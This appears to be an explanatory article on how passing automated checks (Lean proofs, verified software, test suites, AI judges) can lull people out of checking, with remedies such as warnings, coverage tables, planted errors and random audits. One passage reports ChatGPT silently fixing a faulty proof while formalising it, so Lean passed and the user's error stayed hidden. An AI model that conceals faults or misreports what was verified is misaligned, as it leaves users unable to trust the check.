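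The most specific criticism concerns an earlier result, a proof OpenAI announced in September that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. OpenAI published a paper and Lean code, and readers could easily assume that the code confirmed the paper's argument.

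Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared a written proof with its Lean code and found that they don't match. For example, one lemma in the written proof bounds a function using four more derivatives than the quantity being bounded, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves less. For another bound, the formula and the argument behind it both differ. The researchers conclude that the Lean code can't show that the written proof is correct, because the code proves the theorem in another way. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

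A smaller example from the same paper shows how this can happen. For x ≥ −1, the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that squares the wrong factor, giving (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that equals −1, whereas the polynomial equals 1. They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean's pass confirmed the theorem but did not check the user's proof, which was still wrong.

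The same thing could have happened with OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts. If an AI had fixed the sign error while translating the faulty argument into Lean, the Lean version would have passed while the manuscript still contained the error. Checking a translation verifies the original only if someone establishes that the two have the same meaning.

Bastounis and colleagues also show that no computer program can translate ambiguous mathematical prose faithfully in every case, and that the task is in a precise sense harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This is a worst-case result about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from comparing one paper with its code, as the researchers did.

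The Navier–Stokes theorem itself seems to be correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, one of the paper's authors, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The article also describes a 26 October announcement of a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind modern particle physics. OpenAI has not published that proof. The committee of five physicists deciding what to do with it first wants to be convinced that it is correct.

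People outside the company can read the formal statement of the Navier–Stokes result and run the proof checker themselves, but for the Yang–Mills result they have only the company's word and, eventually, the committee's.

The releases also differ in who takes responsibility for them. According to OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs and take responsibility for their correctness. The company described the October manuscripts as raw research data and warned that the unformalised ones might contain errors, which mathematicians are left to find.

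### Where verified software goes wrong

Programmers can also prove that software meets its specification. Researchers have looked for bugs in such software, and their findings suggest where the remaining risk lies.

Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Distributed systems coordinate several computers, for instance so that a database keeps working when one fails. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results.

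| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk | 11 | A server that crashed while saving its state could lose data |
| The specification | 3 | Nothing required the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| The verification tools | 2 | The tools could report success after the prover had crashed |

They found no errors in the protocols for coordinating the computers, which are notoriously hard to get right and were the main target of the proofs. The bugs were in the assumptions the proofs relied on, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code. The missing requirement in the specification is serious in practice, because a payment system could carry out a transfer twice and still satisfy a specification without it.

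Bainbridge's question applies to the two faults in the tools. If the prover crashes and the tools report success, the user sees an ordinary pass for an unverified program. Fonseca and colleagues then wrote tests of the assumptions, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. In these systems, proof had reduced the remaining problem to one that ordinary testing could largely handle.

Research on compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, supports the same conclusion. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. When the compiled versions of a program behaved differently, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

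One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of a program. The researchers found errors in its front end, which reads the source code and which the developers had not yet verified. Two other errors involved the formal description of the processor, which left out a limit on how large a number can fit into an instruction. The developers had assumed that the next program in the chain would reject numbers that were too large, and it did.

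The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's verified stages, though all the other compilers had bugs in the equivalent stages. By early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they had found no errors that produced wrong code, even after about six years of processor time. Their random programs left out some language features, such as floating-point arithmetic, but within the features they covered, the proof had removed a whole class of errors instead of moving them.

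Both studies examined software by specialists who wrote careful proofs and published their assumptions. A company that verifies one component and advertises the whole product as verified may leave much larger gaps.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty checker contributed to one of the largest computer failures on record. On 19 July 2024 an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software made Windows computers around the world crash and restart repeatedly. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, and reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

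CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong. Falcon compares activity on a computer with patterns that the company updates frequently. The definition for one type of pattern listed 21 fields, but the part of Falcon that supplied the values provided only 20. This caused no trouble for months because every pattern of that type had a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning "accept anything", so Falcon didn't need to read the missing value.

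One of the patterns sent out on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked the new patterns before release and passed them, because it was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to get a 21st value, read memory outside its list and crashed Windows.

Several earlier checks had also missed the mismatch. Automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field, and a stress test used a pattern that matched any value. The first patterns of this type had also worked on customers' computers. These passes correctly showed that patterns with a wildcard were safe, but none of them covered a specific value in that field. Someone counting the passes might still have thought that the software was well tested.

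CrowdStrike calls the validator's mistake a logic error, but it was also an error in the specification. The validator checked the patterns against a file that listed 21 inputs, and they passed. A second validator using the same file would have passed them too.

CrowdStrike's build tools now compare the number of fields with the number of values, new tests put a specific value in every field, and Falcon checks the length of the list before reading from it. These three changes deal with the kind of mistake that happened in July. The company also began to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers and stopping if problems appear. A staged release can catch even mistakes that nobody has thought of, if they show up quickly, as a crash does.

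This account comes from the company responsible, which had reason to present the outage as an unlucky combination of small faults. But it hired two outside firms to review the software, and the error it describes is specific enough to be embarrassing.

### Two positions on what remains

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis set out the sceptical position in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because others have read the proof, explained it to each other, found simpler versions and used the theorem in their own work, not because a chain of logical steps exists. This process tends to expose errors. They thought proofs that programs are correct would never earn trust in this way, because they are so long and tedious that nobody would read them or pass them on.

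The opposing view is that nobody needs to read a long proof if a machine can check it and people can check the statement. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* quotes Tao as saying that requiring AI to write in a formally verified language "in principle, solves most of the problem" of convincing but incorrect proofs. Buzzard told Live Science he took up formal verification because he feared that human proofs were incomplete and wrong. The article also mentions papers with 20 authors who each understand only part of the argument. The social process that the sceptics describe does not always happen for human proofs either.

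In their 2026 essay, DeMillo and Lipton renew the older argument with three objections. AI may misstate the problem, the software that checks the proof can make mistakes, and nobody learns anything from an unreadable proof, even if it is correct. As a practical test, they propose that a company with an important result send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions.

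The objection about misstated problems is sound, as the Erdős case shows, but checking the definitions is still less work than reviewing a human proof, where mathematicians have to examine the definitions and every step. The objection about fallible software is weaker than the critics suggest. Their list of things a reader must trust includes the AI's own reasoning, but the kernel checks the finished proof however the AI arrived at it. They also predict that formal provers will always report failure on interesting theorems, which is hard to reconcile with their complaint about the number of AI proofs that Lean has accepted.

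Their objection about understanding is the hardest to answer, and it applies even to correct proofs. A proof that nobody understands may satisfy someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but not someone who wants to use its ideas elsewhere. Tao shares part of this concern. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he warns that results may arrive faster than people can review and absorb them. In software, people often care mainly that a program works, so the objection has less force until somebody has to change the program.

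### Four questions about the remainder

The two positions differ on how much work is left after a pass. For a particular checker, the answer depends partly on whether the remaining work is smaller than the original task, whether it is easier, whether people can reuse what they do, and whether they will notice when something is wrong.

| | Proof checker | Test suite | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller? | Yes for most theorems, less so for software | Only for the cases tested | Only if the judge points to evidence |
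| Easier? | Usually, for an expert | Yes for each case, no for finding missing cases | Often no |
| Reusable? | Yes, including any mistakes | Yes, until requirements change | Partly |
| Visible when wrong? | Sometimes | If the program crashes, less often otherwise | Rarely |

How much automated checking shrinks the verification problem depends on the statement being proved. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state and uses only whole numbers, while Andrew Wiles's proof of it fills more than 100 pages. Software often needs a much longer statement. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes the verification of an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. Nobody has to read the proof, which is about 200,000 lines long, to trust the result, but the most abstract specification is still about 4,900 lines. That is shorter than the code, but it still takes a long time to read.

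Each test in a suite is short, and someone at the shop could confirm in seconds that a £100 order should cost £90. Missing tests are a much bigger problem because there is no list of them to read. CrowdStrike's staff could have confirmed all 12 test cases and still missed the 21st field.

A bare verdict from an AI judge hardly reduces the work of verification. To check a verdict that a paper supports a claim, a person has to open the paper and decide. If the judge quotes the relevant passage, the person can compare it with the claim, though the passage might mislead out of context. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that using one model to evaluate another provides no external ground truth. They also note that such judges favour longer answers and their own output, and that the order of the answers can affect their verdicts.

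Proof checkers reduce verification work most through reuse. Thousands of theorems rely on the same kernel and library of definitions, so an hour spent checking either benefits all of them. A flaw in either can also affect all of them, which DeMillo and Lipton call a "Single Point of Collapse". Someone still has to read the statement of each new theorem. A test suite can be rerun with almost no effort whenever the code changes, but if a shop changes its discount, the suite keeps checking for the old one.

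People can reuse a measurement of an AI judge's accuracy as long as the model and the type of work stay the same, but the judge's verdict on one document tells them little about the next. Liu and colleagues propose storing an AI's reasoning in a form people can inspect, with its evidence, its limits and a record of who approved it, so later users don't have to start again. But those users may give the approval more weight than it deserves, as they may with any other passed check.

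Bainbridge thought that automatic systems should fail obviously. She observed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the plant is beyond control. ChatGPT similarly hid a fault when it turned a wrong proof into a correct Lean one. Anyone can read a misstated theorem, but a kernel bug may stay hidden until it allows someone to prove something absurd. Tests show crashes clearly, but they don't reveal that a program charges the wrong price in a case they don't cover.

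An AI judge's mistakes are especially hard to spot. A false pass can come with an explanation as fluent as the one for a correct pass, and a second model may make the same error or accept the first model's confident verdict. People usually discover the mistake only through something outside the judge, such as a failed test, a customer complaint or someone reading the source.

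## Ways to keep people checking after a pass

A team that relies on an automated checker can warn people about the checker's mistakes, ask for their judgement before showing them its verdict, or replace the single checkmark with a fuller description. The team can also plant errors for people to find, or audit a sample of the passes. All of these take time, and researchers have tested some far more than others.

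### Warnings

A lawyer in Alabama learned that one of his filings cited an invented case, promised that it wouldn't happen again, and cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports this and an experiment that suggests warnings work better for some tasks than others. Researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them both kinds of task. The warned students were significantly more likely to verify the source summaries. On the mathematics problems the warning made no significant difference, and few students verified anything.

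Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics. Others said they checked less because of the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, concluded that this trust and the time pressure had overridden the warning. The article gives no figures, so it is unclear how much the warning helped with the summaries. A green mark could similarly weaken a warning by giving people a reason to think the warning doesn't apply to the item in front of them.

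General warnings can also make people reject good advice. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment in which high-school students solved puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce this, but students who read it ignored more of the correct ones. The text seems to have made students less willing to accept answers without helping them tell right from wrong.

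*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025) reports an experiment with 208 Korean adults in which people accepted less AI-generated misinformation after a warning that AI can make up plausible falsehoods. They accepted true information about as readily as people who had seen no warning, so the warning did not simply make them doubt everything.

Specific information may work more reliably than general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which people who read descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail became better at spotting its errors in three areas. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading article still influenced those who had read a warning about AI. Telling people that this particular article was inaccurate reduced its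 influence. But somebody has to find an error before they can point it out. Until then, the most useful warning names what the checker can't catch, for example "this program does not compare sources with claims".

Warnings may also wear off. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites misinformation research in which the effect of preparing people this way weakened after about 13 days without a reminder.

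Giving people the means to check is not enough either. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. People could look up anything but still relied on wrong answers. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people always checked and others never did, and whether they verified an answer depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself.

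People who consulted a second AI system tended to be more accurate, while those who searched the web did not. But the researchers had planted the wrong answers, so a second AI was not especially likely to repeat them. Real AI models often make the same errors, so a second one would probably help less in ordinary use.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

Cognitive forcing functions are devices that interrupt quick decisions, such as the checklists and deliberate pauses used in medicine and aviation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three of them with AI advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some people saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide alone before they could see the suggestion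 and revise their answer, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these three designs than when the suggestion appeared immediately. They still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

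Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from those recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions with longer work. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted fault, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. Participants first judged whether the work was ready. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

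The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. People nevertheless found the what-if question more helpful, so, as in 2021, their opinions were a poor guide to which design worked.

Studies of online workers may overstate both overreliance and the benefit of a remedy, because these workers earn more by hurrying. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares 13 studies. Nine found automation bias, and the other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Experts can still be affected, though, since British film readers missed more cancers when they used software that failed to mark those cancers.

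None of these forcing experiments tested a pass. A team could apply the idea to a pass by having people record their concerns about the work before they see the mark. Telling the British film readers to look first doesn't seem to have protected them, so a written record is probably safer. Their software's output was also never allowed to cancel a recall, which suggests that a pass should not remove a concern someone has already written down. Liu and Gao's separate verification step does something similar for AI reviewers.

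The drawback is that a checker saves no reading time if people read everything as though it didn't exist. Hiding the mark can also be difficult. If a project asks people to review a change only after its tests have passed, reviewers can infer the result from the request. People can also do the checks without paying attention. Bainbridge noted that plants traditionally had operators fill in a log to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

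### Showing coverage instead of one mark

The citation checker could replace its 40 green marks with a short table showing, for example, that three of the 40 matches were only approximate and that 95 sentences in the report have no citation.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does each source exist? | Yes for 37 of 40, whose titles and authors match a database entry |
| Which sources could the checker not decide on? | References 8, 21 and 33, where the closest entry has a different title or author |
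| Does each source support the sentence that cites it? | Not tested for any of the 40 |
| Are the sentences without a citation correct? | Not tested for any of the 95 |

The table shows how many items the checker left untested and lists the undecided references so that a reader can look them up. It gives no overall verdict that could be misread. Reading it takes a few seconds, but someone has to write down the questions that matter to the reader, including those the checker can't answer.

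No published experiment seems to have compared such a display with plain marks. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, summarises the nearest evidence, which concerns AI systems that highlight doubtful parts of their output. When people researched cars with an AI tool, highlighting the words the model had considered improbable more than doubled their accuracy, especially where the model was wrong. The same kind of highlight did not help programmers, but they worked faster and wrote code that did better on tests when the highlights showed which parts they would probably have to edit.

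This suggests that a coverage table should use the reader's questions. "Not tested: whether the source supports the sentence" is more useful than "metadata match: 0.93". The experiment on false headlines is also encouraging, since people stopped giving extra credence to unlabelled headlines once the true ones that had passed a check were labelled too. The browser padlock is a reason for caution, because people found the panel behind it reassuring even though it accurately described what the browser had tested. A coverage table could also draw attention away from the tested rows, making a false pass there harder to notice.

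A display can also include arguments against the work. According to Passi and colleagues, people found 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries when they also had the AI's criticisms of those summaries. When an AI's one-sided explanation was wrong, people judged claims about 20% more accurately if they saw arguments for and against instead. The evidence comes from older models, and Passi and colleagues warn that people can find such explanations convincing even when they contain fabrications.

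### Planted errors

Airports keep baggage screeners alert with a method called threat image projection. The software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. Otherwise, it notifies the screener of the miss. This makes threats less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect. Unlike film readers, screeners also learn about their misses.

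In laboratory visual searches, people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) reports that several attempts to correct this failed, but that short periods with frequent targets and feedback on every answer helped. People then kept a suitable threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped.

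At real checkpoints, projected images also measure how well screeners do. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used them to show that detection gets worse in longer sessions when the workload is high. Such data can't show whether screeners find more real bombs, because real bombs are too rare.

Feedback also helps people who work with AI. Scientific American describes an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in which feedback on each item and cash for correct answers reduced people's deference to a faulty AI but did not eliminate it.

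Bainbridge thought that making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it. Threat image projection largely avoids this problem, since the scanner doesn't malfunction and screeners learn from the message that the threat was fake. The problem is harder to avoid with a checker, because an error planted in passed work looks exactly like a false pass. A reviewer who doesn't learn that it was planted will think the checker is worse than it is.

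Planted errors also make people raise more false alarms. The model of the reader's threshold from the section on numbers gives a rough estimate of how many. Take 1,000 passed reports, of which 23 contain a real error. A reader who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would miss about nine of the 23 and wrongly query 41 correct reports. If the team plants errors until one report in ten contains one, and the reader adjusts to that rate, the reader would miss only about three of the real errors but query 168 correct reports. The team would find about six more real errors and get about 127 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or if the reader started out less careful than the model assumes.

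Finally, somebody has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them, because a forgotten security flaw can be exploited even if the team planted it deliberately.

### Auditing a random sample of passes

An audit finds out how many errors the passes contain. The team picks passed items at random, and someone examines each one thoroughly, as if no checker had seen it. If the residual error rate is r, the chance that n audited items contain no error is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean audit, set this chance to 5%:

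(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 audited passes contain no errors, the residual error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This means that if the rate were 1% or more, an audit of 300 passes would find no errors at most 5% of the time.

The sample grows in proportion as the tolerated rate falls. The last column assumes ten minutes per item.

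| Tolerated residual error rate | Clean audits needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 5 hours |
| 5% | 60 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 hours |

These figures assume that the audit finds no errors. If it finds one error in 300 items, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 475 items with only that one error to get back to 1%. A good checker can easily fail such an audit. If the true rate is 0.5%, half of what the team tolerates, the chance of finding no errors in 300 items is only about 22%.

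Auditors miss errors too. If they find only half of them, roughly as the medical students did without software, a clean audit of 300 items shows that the error rate is below 2%, rather than below 1%. The result also stops applying when the work changes, so an audit of an AI agent's code from before an update is weak evidence about the code it writes afterwards.

The number of audited items matters much more than the percentage. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends that students verify every reference from a general-purpose chatbot, but only a 25% sample from tools that draw on a bibliographic index. For a list of 40 references, the sample is ten. If four of the 40 don't support their sentences, a random ten will miss all four 30% of the time. Even if nine were bad, the sample would miss them all slightly more than 5% of the time. It is better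 to check every reference in a list this short. For 10,000 references, a 25% sample would be 2,500, far more than the 300 needed to show that the rate of bad references is below 1%.

An audit ensures that someone regularly reads passed work closely, though it doesn't correct the passes that nobody examined. Its result could go into the coverage table, for example as "no invented source among 300 audited passes".

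### Regular work without the checker

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if managers dismissed that idea, practise on a simulator. Reviewers could likewise examine some work without a checker. No study discussed here has tested whether this keeps people good at judging whether a pass is correct, but experiments on learning suggest that how people use an aid matters.

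*Ascertaining Learning* (2026) describes a study of nearly 1,000 secondary-school students. Those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better during mathematics practice than students who never had it, but worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints and withheld answers did not have this effect. MIT News reports a similar loss among 67 people in a four-week study of AI help with judging news. Their ability to spot false news unaided fell by 15 percentage points. The researchers distinguish AI that acts as a coach from AI that acts as a crutch. Experienced reviewers may lose less, because students and news readers are still learning.

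Reviewers can practice without making the work less safe by examining a change on their own before running the checker. The checker will catch some of what they missed, so they get feedback on those errors. The only drawback is the extra time.

### Choosing by cost and time

A remedy's value depends on the errors it prevents. In the example where 2.3% of passed reports contain an error, suppose an undetected error costs £10,000. If readers behave like the medical students, they find about 22% of the errors in passed work, compared with 51% in work without a checker. A remedy that fully restored their attention would save 0.0229 × 0.287 × £10,000, or about £66 per report. That might pay for an hour of careful reading before anyone sees the mark. If the error cost £100, the remedy would save 66p, enough for little more than a coverage table.

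The remedies also differ in how much work they take as volume grows. Judging each item before seeing the checker's verdict takes time on every item, so it suits work where a single miss could do serious harm, such as a cancer screening or a change to a payment system. An audit of 300 passes takes the same work whether there are 1,000 passes or a million, so it suits large volumes. Planted errors make most sense where the same people examine a long stream of similar items. Someone with only ten minutes for the report with 40 citations would do best to check a few sentences where a mistake would matter most, and let the checker confirm that the sources exist.

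When the tolerated error rate is very low, neither reading nor auditing is practical. A team that needs fewer than one error in 1,000 passes would have to audit 3,000 of them. It may do better to add a different kind of check that is unlikely to make the same mistakes as its current checker.

### What people say about checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of these, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Among those who answered a question about checking, about 75% said they check its output at least some of the time, for instance by comparing it with other online sources. People tended to dislike general warnings about mistakes and responded better to advice to check the results.

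What people say about checking AI answers can differ widely from what they do. Google users clicked on a source in an AI summary in only 1% of visits. People also count very different things as checking. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of students endorsed verification. According to interviews, some went back to the original sources or recalculated figures by hand, while one treated agreement between different AI answers as a check. Another accepted a wrong answer about tax law, which they didn't know well, and concluded that judging such answers requires knowledge of the field.

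Scientists who program also vary in how they check code written with AI. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a recent task they had done with AI. In 52.8% of the accounts, researchers said they ran the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. Running the code is a check of sorts, but code with a wrong formula can still run.

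The researchers' confidence in their evaluation had no reliable connection with how they had checked. It depended more on their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more.

*Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026), a survey of 432 students, suggests that people are willing to verify AI output when they see a risk and feel able to check. The survey measured intentions at one point in time, not behaviour, but its results fit what the other studies found. A green mark makes the risk look smaller, and people who seldom check anything by hand may also doubt they would find the error.
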